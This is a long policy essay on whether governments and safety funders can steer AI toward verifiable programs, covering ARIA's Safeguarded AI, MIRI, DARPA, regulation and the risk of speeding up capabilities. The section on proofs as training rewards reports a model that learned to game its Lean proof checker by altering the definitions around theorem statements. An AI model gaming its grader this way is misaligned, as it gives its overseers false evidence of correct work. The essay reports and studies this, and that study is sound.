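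The project's fame in the early 1980s did, however, prompt rivals to start Alvey in Britain and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies. The essayist Gwern writes that the American military's research agency used the Japanese threat to win money from Congress for its Strategic Computing programme. The programme's aims included tanks that could navigate on their own, according to a 1992 New York Times story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. A government that loudly announced a national push for program-based AI today might similarly provoke others into spending more on AI of every kind, including military AI.

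### How solar power got cheap

Policy has shifted one technology, solar power, but it took several countries and about forty years. In the 1970s the United States paid for research on solar panels and bought some for public use. According to slides by Nemet (2019), who studies the history of solar energy, solar electricity then cost $7,000 per megawatt-hour, far too much for anyone with access to a power grid. Japan came next, according to his Econbrowser summary, *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*. In 1994 it began the first large programme of rooftop subsidies, with payments designed to shrink over time, as the subsidy for pump programs does.

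Germany made the biggest push for solar power. Its feed-in tariff gave anyone who produced renewable electricity a long-term contract at more than the retail price. MacroPolo (2021) reports that Germany raised the tariff substantially in 2000 and 2004 and that its renewables market soon quadrupled. Investors could count on demand, and German companies developed equipment that automated panel production. Chinese entrepreneurs then built enormous factories, and from 2013 China was also the largest market. According to Nemet, solar electricity became cheap around 2017.

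While solar power was still a tiny industry, the German government set the price producers received and let them choose their panels. Other countries could have ignored the tariff, but it gave their manufacturers a reason to join in, and Italy and Spain copied the policy. In the pump model, the foreign towns also began buying programs, so each subsidy narrowed the gap by more than one purchase.

Germans paid heavily for a solar policy whose benefits went mostly to others. Project Syndicate's *The Birth of a Power Source* defends the policy but repeats the complaint that it filled a cloudy country with panels, many of them Chinese. About 85% of production was in China by the time of the interview in Gearino's *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*.

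A tariff for AI would have to pay for a safety property, such as a machine-checked proof that the software on a medical pump stays within its dose limits, and let suppliers decide how to provide it. Payments would also have to last long enough for companies to build a business on them.

But AI differs from electricity in ways that make this harder. A kilowatt-hour is the same whatever produces it, so solar power only had to become cheaper, whereas a program-based assistant would also have to do what customers expect of a language model. The costs of coal and gas plants had mostly stopped falling, but neural networks are still improving quickly, so a subsidy that closes this year's gap may be too small next year. Solar panels are also identical factory goods, and it isn't clear that verified software gets cheaper in the same way as people make more of it. The Breakthrough Institute's *How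 Solar Panels Became Cheap* casts doubt on the idea that production experience alone explains even the fall in solar prices, and cites research by Nemet on other causes.

Solar power's success then locked in one design, crystalline silicon, which nearly all panels now use. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) proposes that governments reserve part of the market for alternative designs or pay a higher tariff for them. The same method could keep program-based AI available without making it dominant. For example, a government could require readable or proven software in a small set of public systems, which would keep some engineers and suppliers practiced in making it.

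### The case that neural networks won on merit

Some economists doubt that lock-in explains much. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that markets rarely stay stuck with a clearly worse technology, because whoever owns a better one can profit by helping people switch. Arthur's most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which its inventor arranged in 1873 partly to stop the typing bars from jamming. Arthur cites a report that the rival Dvorak layout is 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the evidence for Dvorak's advantage is weak.

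AI's own history strongly supports the sceptics. If popularity decided everything, symbolic AI would still dominate, because it had the researchers, the programming languages and the students, and in Japan it had a national programme and custom-built computers. Neural networks started far behind and overtook it using chips designed for games. They also won on the hardware that hand-written programs used, since the first network to beat Stockfish's hand-written formula ran on ordinary processors.

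Companies that are heavily invested in neural networks still use programs where programs work better. Google makes its own AI chips, but it chose AlphaEvolve's readable code over a neural network to schedule work in its data centres.

A technology's merit depends on how much work people have put into it. Arthur's example is the steam car. Petrol cars gained their lead in America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two models were temporarily better than steam cars, and large manufacturers then switched to petrol. In 1970 a NASA study concluded that a modern steam engine for a car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. Nobody knows how good steam cars would be after a century of equal investment. Hooker says that in AI, too, it is hard to find out how a neglected idea would have fared with different hardware.

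Networks probably replaced hand-written rules in vision and language because they worked better, since the rules had decades of support and still failed. There is much less evidence that networks are better than hybrids in which a network writes most of a system as code, because few people had seriously tried hybrids before 2024 and the same language models are now improving them.

How long a subsidy for switching to programs must last depends on why programs trail networks for the system in question. If they trail only because fewer people use them, the subsidy can end once enough people have switched. If they trail because networks do the job better, and more experience would improve neither much, developers will return to networks when the subsidy ends, and only a permanent subsidy or a law would prevent that.

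## What safety-minded funders and governments have tried

Funders who worry about AI safety have mostly paid for research, hoping to produce a design so useful that developers would adopt it. Governments have written rules that affect architecture mainly by accident. Nobody has paid AI developers to choose programs over neural networks in the way Germany's solar tariff paid anyone who sold clean electricity, whatever equipment they chose.

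### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million (roughly $77 million). Dalrymple, who had led the paper that defined guaranteed safe AI, directed the program. According to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation.

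Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within agreed limits. The most capable models available would stay in a secure facility, where they would help experts write a world model and a specification. They would also search for proofs and train a narrower neural network that is easy to verify. Only that network would leave the facility, with a certificate that a proof checker had accepted. For example, a town would receive a pump controller, a bound on the chance of a burst pipe, and a simpler backup controller for situations the proof didn't cover.

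ARIA's plan, like the guaranteed safe AI framework behind it, did not require the deployed AI to be a program. Dalrymple quoted Sutton's bitter lesson as a reason not to write the world models' contents by hand. ARIA would build a general language for the models, AI "copilots" would help fill them in, and teams of people would audit them.

He organised the programme around three claims that sceptics make, and planned a demonstration against each.

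| Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A modelling tool for experts who aren't mathematicians, with a proof checker | ARIA expanded it |
| AI that provably meets a specification can't compete | A learned controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
| Nobody would use such AI | An organisation running it in production | ARIA dropped the full-scale stage and turned to cybersecurity |

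#### Why a small programme might have changed the race

Dalrymple wanted to change what governments and companies believed was possible. In his estimate, they believed guaranteed AI would need 30 years of research before it could protect the world from dangerous AI, and would earn 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI in the meantime. He thought a successful programme would shift those beliefs to 13 years and 6%, and he expected the real figures to be 10 years and 20%.

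A simple game shows why those numbers matter. The figures below are invented, but the structure follows his model. Suppose two rival powers could each earn 100 a year from unconstrained AI for 40 years. If both race, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that wipes out everything, so each expects 2,000. If only one races, the chance is 40%, and the racer expects 2,400. If both hold back, each earns a small share until the research is finished and the full 100 a year after that:

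```
both hold back = years × share × 100 + (40 − years) × 100
```

| Years of research | Share earned meanwhile | Each expects if both hold back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 1,090 | Both prefer the race |
| 20 | 5% | 2,100 | A deal helps both, but each gains by breaking it |
| 13 | 6% | 2,778 | Each keeps the deal if it trusts the other |

Game theorists call the last case a stag hunt. Trust still matters, because a power that holds back alone expects only about 1,670 and would do better to race too. Dalrymple hoped the programme would move the world from the first row to the last, so he set targets of under 15 years and over 5%.

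The result depends heavily on how dangerous the players think the race is. If they put the chance of disaster at 10%, racing together is worth 3,600, far more than any deal in the table. Research on guarantees can shorten the wait and raise the interim profits, but it does little to convince a sceptical government that the danger is real.

#### The cancelled machine-learning grant

The largest award was to be £18 million for the second demonstration, with Yoshua Bengio as scientific director. In spring 2025 ARIA offered up to five teams 3.5 months of funding to prepare bids. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for final proposals, set unusual conditions. The money would go to one non-profit organisation in Britain, with strong security for its model weights and a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity. Companies and universities could take part only by creating a separate non-profit.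 Bidders also needed at least £3.6 million in outside commitments. The deadline was 1 October 2025.

ARIA stopped the selection before choosing anyone. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He came to think that many of the abilities he needed would arrive "soon by default", which made a dedicated team seem much less valuable. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably not pick a winner, the officer suggested stopping the selection immediately.

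His reasoning looks right for most of the cancelled work. The grant would have paid for models that translate experts' knowledge into formal language and find proofs, and general models have since become much better at both. His reasoning is weaker for the part that would have trained certified controllers. AI companies have a commercial reason to improve at mathematics and coding, but little reason to show that a certified pump controller outperforms uncertified ones. That demonstration was meant to answer the claim that safe systems can't compete, which, if true, would fail the strategy's second condition.

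#### What replaced the gatekeeper

ARIA had also chosen nine teams to explore applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA let these projects finish but dropped the larger stage planned to follow.

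The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The gatekeeper plan relied on that hypothesis, because a company that can buy direct access to a powerful model doesn't need to wait for a certified product, and a malicious user won't wait for one.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May 2026 Ammann wrote in a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme would work on making society more resilient instead. The £18 million moved to the tools.

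Her argument starts from a different bottleneck, which is that AI agents can now write software far faster than anyone can check it. The programme is therefore building an open-source toolkit that lets many agents produce verified work in parallel. One part is a database that stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, and can reject a change without a valid proof. If an agent lowered the pump's limit from 8 to 6 bar, it would have to prove that the new program still met the specification, and the database would recheck only what the change affected.

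Another part is a set of interfaces meant to show reviewers the hidden assumptions and odd cases in a specification. Ammann also lists how steerable AI agents will remain through 2030 as an open question, because the plan depends on their help.

The programme's first application is cybersecurity. ARIA has given £22 million, 37% of the programme's total, to eight projects on production software and hardware, including ways to contain AI agents and to protect code on millions of Android devices. Under a further call, which accepts proposals on a rolling basis, teams work in eight-week sprints while a separate team attacks what they build. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet instead of over dedicated wires. An intruder could use that connection to send false readings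 to a pump controller.

The new programme is closer to program-based AI than the old one in one respect. The old programme would have deployed verified neural networks, whereas the new one mostly funds verified code that neural networks help to write. But it has given up the larger aim of deciding how powerful AI reaches the public. Its proofs will cover some of the software that AI systems interact with, while companies continue to release the models.

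It is too early to judge the tools. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, more than the 10 to 16 it had announced in a call that offered up to £3.5 million for the first year. Together they were supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. At least seven had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, though they may have finished their work. ARIA also paid six teams to work on questions such as how to combine different people's preferences about risk. Under the 2025 schedule, developers would finish the software platform in August or September 2027, only a few months before the programme ends, so its use will depend on people whom ARIA no longer funds.

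### Two attempts to do without large neural networks

Safeguarded AI was designed to use neural networks and add proofs of safety. Earlier, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had tried to develop foundations for AI that avoided gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks by adjusting their weights step by step to reduce error.

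The project began in 2017, and MIRI's *2018 Update* described it publicly and invited software engineers to join. Researchers looked for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", tried to identify parts of thinking that could be very transparent, and experimented with particular alignment problems. MIRI kept the results private by default, which reduced the risk of spreading a new route to powerful AI but also kept outsiders from finding mistakes or building on the work.

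Two years later Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. They had lost hope partly because progress was slow and they thought advanced AI might arrive before they finished. Soares didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the research.

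MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was then its largest donor, gave $4.38 million that year. The money also paid for research on the theory of agents, which MIRI did publish. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the researchers behind that work, later received one of ARIA's theory grants.

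MIRI's project is weak evidence about program-based AI in general, because a small group worked on it for about three years, largely in secret and before today's coding models existed. It was also more ambitious than writing software with a language model. The project does count against the hope that a few very able people can invent a rival to deep learning from scratch before deep learning produces advanced AI. MIRI's leaders eventually turned to politics, and now campaign for an international halt to the race toward superintelligence.

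*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London start-up Conjecture, proposed building "predictably boundable systems" instead of an artificial general intelligence that somebody would then have to align. An engineer should be able to say beforehand what such a system can't do. Conjecture considered this a much simpler goal than aligning a general intelligence, and a useful step toward a full solution. It complained that most other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general AI they could.

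Conjecture's web page *Cognitive Emulation* contrasts two ways of building AI. The usual way is to train a huge model as the system's "brain", make it as general as possible, and connect it to tools and an open environment. Conjecture would instead train language models for specific, predictable tasks and build a system from components, using those models sparingly. This resembles Segerie and Gédéon's constructability, except that Conjecture's components may include language models.

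On that page, Conjecture offers a way to automate business workflows with "reliable AI macros", which customers would then extend to harder tasks. This is a sensible product, but it is far from a system that could replace a frontier model. As a private company that needs revenue, Conjecture also faces the problem it identified in others. Customers pay for ability, and a system built from components has to match general models that improve every few months.

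### American defence research

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, has committed much more money to a similar idea. In September 2018 it announced it would spend more than $2 billion on a campaign called AI Next. DARPA described hand-written rules as the first wave of AI and statistical learning as the second. It wanted a third, in which machines would build explanatory models of their surroundings and adapt to context.

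That sum is about 26 times the budget of Safeguarded AI, but it covered many new and existing programmes, many of them unrelated to symbolic methods. Less than two years later OpenAI released GPT-3, and the industry put its money into the second wave. DARPA could pay universities and defence contractors to explore another design, but like Japan's ministry in the 1980s, it had no control over what companies sold.

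DARPA's most direct investment in hybrid systems is Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), announced in 2022. Velasquez, who led the comparison of neurosymbolic systems and scaling in *PNAS Nexus*, has managed the programme. It combines symbolic reasoning with learning from data and requires evidence that the result is safe. In its test, an autonomous system must explore a crowded city without help and report where friendly, hostile and neutral people are and which routes are safe. Programmes of this kind usually cost tens of millions of dollars.

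The small vehicle models that Velasquez and colleagues reported are valuable to an army whose vehicles can't carry the hardware that large models need, but they have not given the makers of general assistants a reason to change their designs.

DARPA has had a clearer success with verified software. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led a programme called HACMS that put formally verified components into real machines. Ammann reports that the components withstood sustained attack by testers, including on a manned helicopter. The effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the software, which limited how widely others could use the approach. ARIA is now betting that AI has removed that limit.

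### Rules that act on the choice of architecture

Research grants work only if developers like the result. A law or a purchasing rule can act on developers who don't.

Purchasing is the policy tool most like a solar tariff, and industrial safety standards already steer buyers toward programs. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, rates techniques for each of four safety levels. Its 2010 edition marks artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" at the top three. An engineer who wanted a neural network to decide when the town's pump must stop would have to justify departing from the standard, but one who used the four-line program would not. In aviation, the usual route to certification requires developers to trace the code in critical flight software back to written requirements, which they cannot do in the ordinary way for a network's weights.

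These standards have kept explicit programs in control of aircraft and factory shutdown systems for decades. They apply where a failure kills people in an obvious way and the job is narrow enough to write code for. No government requires anything comparable when it buys a general-purpose AI assistant, and European regulators have been writing guidance for allowing machine-learned components in aircraft.

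Liability makes opaque systems more expensive for their makers when something goes wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove. If a controller bursts a pipe and floods a house, the maker of a readable program can show the court what the code did with that day's sensor readings, but the maker of a neural network may have no comparable way to rebut the presumption.

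Liability rules give developers a modest incentive to build readable systems, though no one seems to have designed them for that purpose. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Liability also does little about the worst outcomes, since a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

The EU AI Act makes the most direct distinction between architectures, in a recital that excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by people from what counts as AI. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the water supply. A town that installs a learned controller for its pumps must therefore meet requirements for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, while a hand-written program for the same job creates no duties under the Act. Programs written by a language model are harder to classify,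 because people didn't define all their rules. The Act doesn't favour symbolic systems as such, since those that draw their own inferences from stored knowledge also count as AI.

This may push a few buyers toward simple programs, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks and to report incidents, but it doesn't require a quantitative guarantee.

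A licensing regulator could set the highest acceptable chance of a given harm and require developers to prove that a system stays below it before release. Few general language models could pass today, so the rule would favour narrow systems with a readable world model. A neural network with a verified gatekeeper around it could also qualify.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, supports something close to this. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes requirements that get stricter as a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence increase. Developers of a system strong in all three would need approval before training it, and a safety case showing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. They would also face strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Makers of narrower tools would face lighter rules.

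*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the British campaign group ControlAI, goes further. It would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and prohibit AI systems whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. The second rule comes close to writing Conjecture's research goal into law, and ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, used to work at Conjecture. A hand-written program would easily meet that rule, but a large network trained to be as general as possible probably wouldn't, because its developers find out what it can do by testing it after training. No country has enacted either plan.

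A regulator who demanded proofs would also have a practical problem because, as Ammann points out, a proof helps only people who have good reason to believe it describes the system they are buying. She lists this among the programme's unsolved questions, along with how to check a proof without seeing a company's secrets.

Limits on training compute would influence architecture indirectly. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations a second to run one. Finished programs like the pump controller or AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule would run far below these limits. Developers who could no longer improve their models by scaling would have more reason to try built-in structure, search and code. But the cap would also limit the coding models that write the programs, so it would slow program-based development as well as scaling.

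No law caps the computation used to train an AI model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26. Developers who cross these thresholds must publish plans or assess risks, but they may continue training.

Prizes reward a result and let competitors choose the method, which makes them cheap and easy to organise. In August 2025, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge paid its winner $4 million for a system that finds and repairs software flaws. The winning team combined language models with conventional program-analysis tools because that combination worked. ARC Prize also pays for scores, whether they come from programs or from neural network weights. To favour the safer design, a prize would have to tie part of the payment to a machine-checked proof, or to whether outside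 reviewers could find planted faults.

### How the sums compare

Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year, around a thousand times Safeguarded AI's total budget for more than three years. In the year to January 2025, NVIDIA's data-centre business took in about as much as that budget every six hours. The cancelled £18 million grant was less than a quarter of the $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave as a minimum cost for training GPT-4, a 2023 model.

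None of these programmes has led a leading developer to change the architecture of its main models, and the companies that use program search or verified code adopted them for their own reasons. One of the programmes, Safeguarded AI, changed course because of the frontier models whose use it had hoped to change.

The same money is a large sum for formal verification. If a year of an expert's work costs £150,000, the £22 million for cybersecurity would buy about 147 person-years, enough for seven proofs the size of seL4's at the 2009 pace, without help from AI. ARIA can therefore use its funds to decide which pieces of critical software get proofs in the next few years, but it can't decide what kind of AI attacks that software or writes the rest of it.

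## Whether safety funding for program synthesis speeds up AI capabilities

Safety funding too small to redirect AI companies can still help them, because they can use the published research. This risk is unusually high for program synthesis, since a method that finds good programs is useful to anyone who writes software, including people who build neural networks. For example, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is readable code, and Google can use the computing power the rule freed to train larger networks.

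Research on program-based AI could speed up AI progress in general by supplying training tasks, better coding agents, harnesses, ways to learn from less data, and systems that need so little compute that they can run anywhere.

### Proofs as training rewards

AI companies now do much of their training by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Hard tasks with reliable automatic scoring are therefore valuable, and formal verification can supply them. For example, a company could give a model a pump's specification and ask for a controller with a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker would score the answer 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, without anyone having to read it.

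In an interview that ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, said that frontier companies were eager for challenging new tasks to train their next models. He said that examples such as a verified firewall could be "invaluable" to them. The programme would release its toolkit as open source so that the companies could use it to advance formal reasoning. He called this a "win-win" because models that get better at proofs also make the tools more useful.

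He also thought proofs would make better rewards than unit tests because they are "much harder" to cheat. A model trained on proofs might get less practice at fooling its grader, which would improve safety.

Models can still cheat. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes training a language model to write Lean proofs. Around the 80th training step, the pass rate jumped. The checker confirmed that each file compiled and kept the theorem's statement unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the statement. In the pump's case, it could have left the line about 8 bar alone and added a definition under which no pressure counts as 8 or more. Of 1,024 proofs from the model that had learned to cheat, 97.9% compiled but only 27.9% were valid. Meituan's team wrote a stricter checker and restarted from step 80, and 16 steps later 48.7% of the proofs were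 valid. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on similar training, also reports "specification hacking", which led to a harder, filtered set of problems.

There are other reasons to doubt the "win-win". AI companies can train on the tasks as soon as ARIA releases them, while the public benefits only once water companies and power grids run verified software. Skill at proofs may also help attackers. A proof often fails because some input breaks the program, as the broken sensor does to the pump controller, and attackers who find such inputs in other people's software can use them to break in. The largest worry is that practice at proofs might make a model better at reasoning in general.

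### What proof training has done for general models

Published results from 2025 and 2026 show gains mostly on tasks close to the ones the model practised.

| What the model practised | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified code, with two verifiers | Verified code in Rust, with a third verifier | 17.2% | 36.6% |
| Logic puzzles with checked steps | ProofWriter, another logic test | 80.9% | 94.9% |
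| Logic puzzles with checked steps | FOLIO, a logic test that needs extra rules | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| Lean proofs | AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Lean proofs | GPQA Diamond, science questions | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Lean proofs | LiveCodeBench, programming | 82.8% | 81.8% |

The first row is from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026). Training did not include the Rust verifier, so the model must have learned something about verified code in general, not just the quirks of one tool.

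In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) had models solve problems stated in ordinary English by writing arguments as a series of small steps. For each step, a solver looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If it finds none, later steps may build on the conclusion. For instance, the solver rejects the step from "Alex is not a manager" to "Alex lacks access", because Alex might have access as an engineer. A step earns 1 point if it passes every check, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step misuses a rule or makes no progress, and 0.1 if the conclusion doesn't follow.

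Zhang and colleagues report a large gain on ProofWriter, but there they compared the model only with its untrained version and with one trained on worked examples. A model rewarded only for right answers might have improved as much. The problems also have premises already written in formal logic, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that everyday language is more ambiguous and relies on unstated background knowledge.

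In the broadest test, Meituan compared its Lean-trained model with its earlier reasoning model on eight general benchmarks. The Lean-trained model scored up to 2.6 points lower on six and about half a point higher on the other two. The team concluded that proof training had somewhat weakened the model's informal reasoning. The two models also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the proofs, but it shows no sign of a general boost.

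*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, warns that formal and informal benchmarks test different things, so progress on ordinary answers doesn't by itself demonstrate skill at formal proof. By the same reasoning, gains in formal proof may not carry over to ordinary answers. Proof training seems to build a fairly narrow skill so far, but frontier companies publish little about the effects of their training tasks, so a larger effect at their scale could go unreported.

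### Coding agents, harnesses and scarce data

Practice at ordinary programming seems to transfer more widely. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes training coding agents to repair faults in real software, together with a verifier that judges the repairs. The verifier does not prove that a repair is correct, and it missed about a quarter of the wrong repairs that other systems produced. Reinforcement learning still raised the success rate by 7.8 percentage points on software the agents had never trained on, compared with 8.3 points on familiar problems. On a separate benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the success rate rose from 15.7% to 20.2%.

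Better coding agents can speed up AI development because they help build the next generation of AI, as Goertzel points out in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*. Constructability depends on a very capable coding model, so a safety funder who paid to improve that model would be paying for general-purpose programming ability.

A harness spreads even more easily, since anyone can attach it to the model they already use. Schema raised the score of every model its developers tried, so funding it to make agents' beliefs readable would also have given every company a better agent. Companies might not have needed it, though, because OpenAI's and Google's newest models scored nearly as well or better with their providers' own opaque memory.

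Learning from less data would remove one of the limits on AI progress. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle. It adjusts its weights to find the shortest description of that puzzle, which is close to what AlexNot does with programs. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. The paper suggests trying the same idea in drug discovery and protein design, where data is scarce. A method that can design helpful proteins from a few examples could probably also help someone design harmful ones.

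### Programs cheap enough to run anywhere

Segerie and Gédéon worry that if constructability worked, it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor, or to a "compute overhang". Companies have built their data centres for neural networks that need a great deal of computing power. If a program could do the same work with a thousandth of that power, those data centres could run a thousand times as many copies, and nobody would have had time to prepare.

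They aren't very worried about speeding up capabilities, since they consider the project a moonshot. If something works, they write, "we will open the champagne". But they admit that plain code might sometimes run absurdly fast or need absurdly little data. The low odds of success should not reassure a funder much, because the plan's safety benefits also depend on success. A funder who weighs those benefits against the danger should assume success for both.

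Case and Danger see low cost as an advantage. AlexNot runs on hardware that people already own, and they waived copyright on its code and paper. They argue that more symbolic AI could make AI abundant and more secure, and could counter the concentration of power. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay about who will control advanced AI, supports their concern about concentration. It argues that AI is moving into ever larger data centres because more computing power, data and electricity produce more intelligence, and that the few organisations that can afford these data centres may capture most of the value.

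The remedy is less certain. A program that needs little computing power gives everybody a minimum level of ability, but the owner of a data centre can run a million copies and add a large neural network. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with a neural network, the network still supplied most of the correct answers. Such programs would also be hard to regulate, because they would fall far below the computing thresholds that laws now use to identify risky models.

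Goertzel, whose team builds such systems, goes further than Case and Danger. He argues that open, decentralised and neural-symbolic development is the safest route, and probably safer than keeping AI locked inside a large company or government laboratory. He also reports that his team's agents are remarkably good at revising their own code and architecture, an early form of the self-improvement that Segerie and Gédéon fear. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* discusses how to make it hard to "fork" a decentralised network, meaning to copy it and develop a separate version. If he is right that forking is a problem, an ordinary open release is riskier than the network he has in mind.

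### Counting what would have happened anyway

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 for differential development, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Even if every technology arrives eventually, a protective one does more good if it arrives first. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) point to low-emission energy, where governments reduced a risk by advancing a substitute, and recommend advancing defensive and safety technologies in the same way. A verified firewall is a defensive technology, and a readable controller that replaces a neural network is a substitute.

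Sandbrink and colleagues note that the approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. For a funder, this suggests a rough test:

```
net benefit = safety gained
              − capability advanced × share that would not have happened anyway
```

Suppose that one point stands for some fixed change in the chance of a catastrophe. The figures below are invented.

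| Grant | Safety gained | Capability advanced | Share that would not have happened anyway | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search method that nobody else funds | 10 | 15 | 80% | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Proof tasks like those companies already use | 3 | 40 | 5% | 3 − 2 = +1 |

The grant for proof tasks does less for safety than the one for program search and supports much more capability progress, but it is better on balance because companies would have made nearly all of that progress without it. Funders usually look for neglected work because their money makes more difference there, but in a neglected area like program search, it also makes more difference to capabilities.

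The grant's share of the effect depends mostly on timing. If companies would have made similar tasks two months later, and the tasks stay useful for 40 months, the share is 2/40, or 5%. With a three-month delay, the share is 7.5% and the benefit disappears. So whether funding a popular method is beneficial can depend on a difference of a few weeks, which nobody can estimate reliably.

Funders have to count safety gains in the same way. If companies would have trained better provers anyway, funders can't count those provers as a benefit of the grant. The grant's 3 points have to come from work that companies would have skipped, such as writing a specification for a town's water controls.

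The evidence suggests that the ARIA toolkit accounts for a small share of any speedup in AI capabilities. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes a general model that Meituan had trained on Lean-checked proofs two months before Dalrymple's interview. A month after the interview, ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reported large-scale reinforcement learning with Lean and a score of 88% on a benchmark of undergraduate competition problems. Turing's *Lean & Symbolic Reasoning for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* advertises Lean-based data for training and testing models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, more than 35 companies have emerged to sell training environments to AI laboratories. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a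 year, about 13 times Safeguarded AI's total budget.

Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning grant because he expected the abilities he needed to arrive soon anyway, which implies that the toolkit would add little to them. But he also thought that the toolkit's examples could be invaluable to frontier companies. Both could be true if companies have plenty of mathematics problems but few realistic specifications for firewalls and cryptographic protocols. In that case, the most distinctive part of the toolkit would also speed up AI capabilities the most.

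### Secrecy, open release and funding only the checkers

MIRI kept its search for an alternative to gradient descent secret, and in 2018 it explained why by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a pump's pressure sensor is accurate to within 0.2 bar, a reading of 7.9 becomes "between 7.7 and 8.1", and a careful controller stops the motor because the pressure may be over the limit. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Publishing probability theory would have been riskier, because although it couldn't recognise a cat in a picture by itself, it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of idea it would find, so it thought it should delay publishing.

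Secrecy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think more freely. Some had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. The policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether to share it. MIRI expected the policy to substantially hurt its hiring, funding, outside feedback and collaboration. AI researchers routinely posted their papers online for free at the time, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as the most extreme reaction to such worries the outlet had seen.

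Keeping research secret reduces both how much a grant advances capabilities and how much it improves safety. Secrecy makes the most sense for a neglected search method at an early stage. It would achieve almost nothing for Lean training tasks, because companies can make or buy them. MIRI itself thought the danger of advancing capabilities mattered less if deep learning was already close to general AI, since a new idea would then have little time to influence the field.

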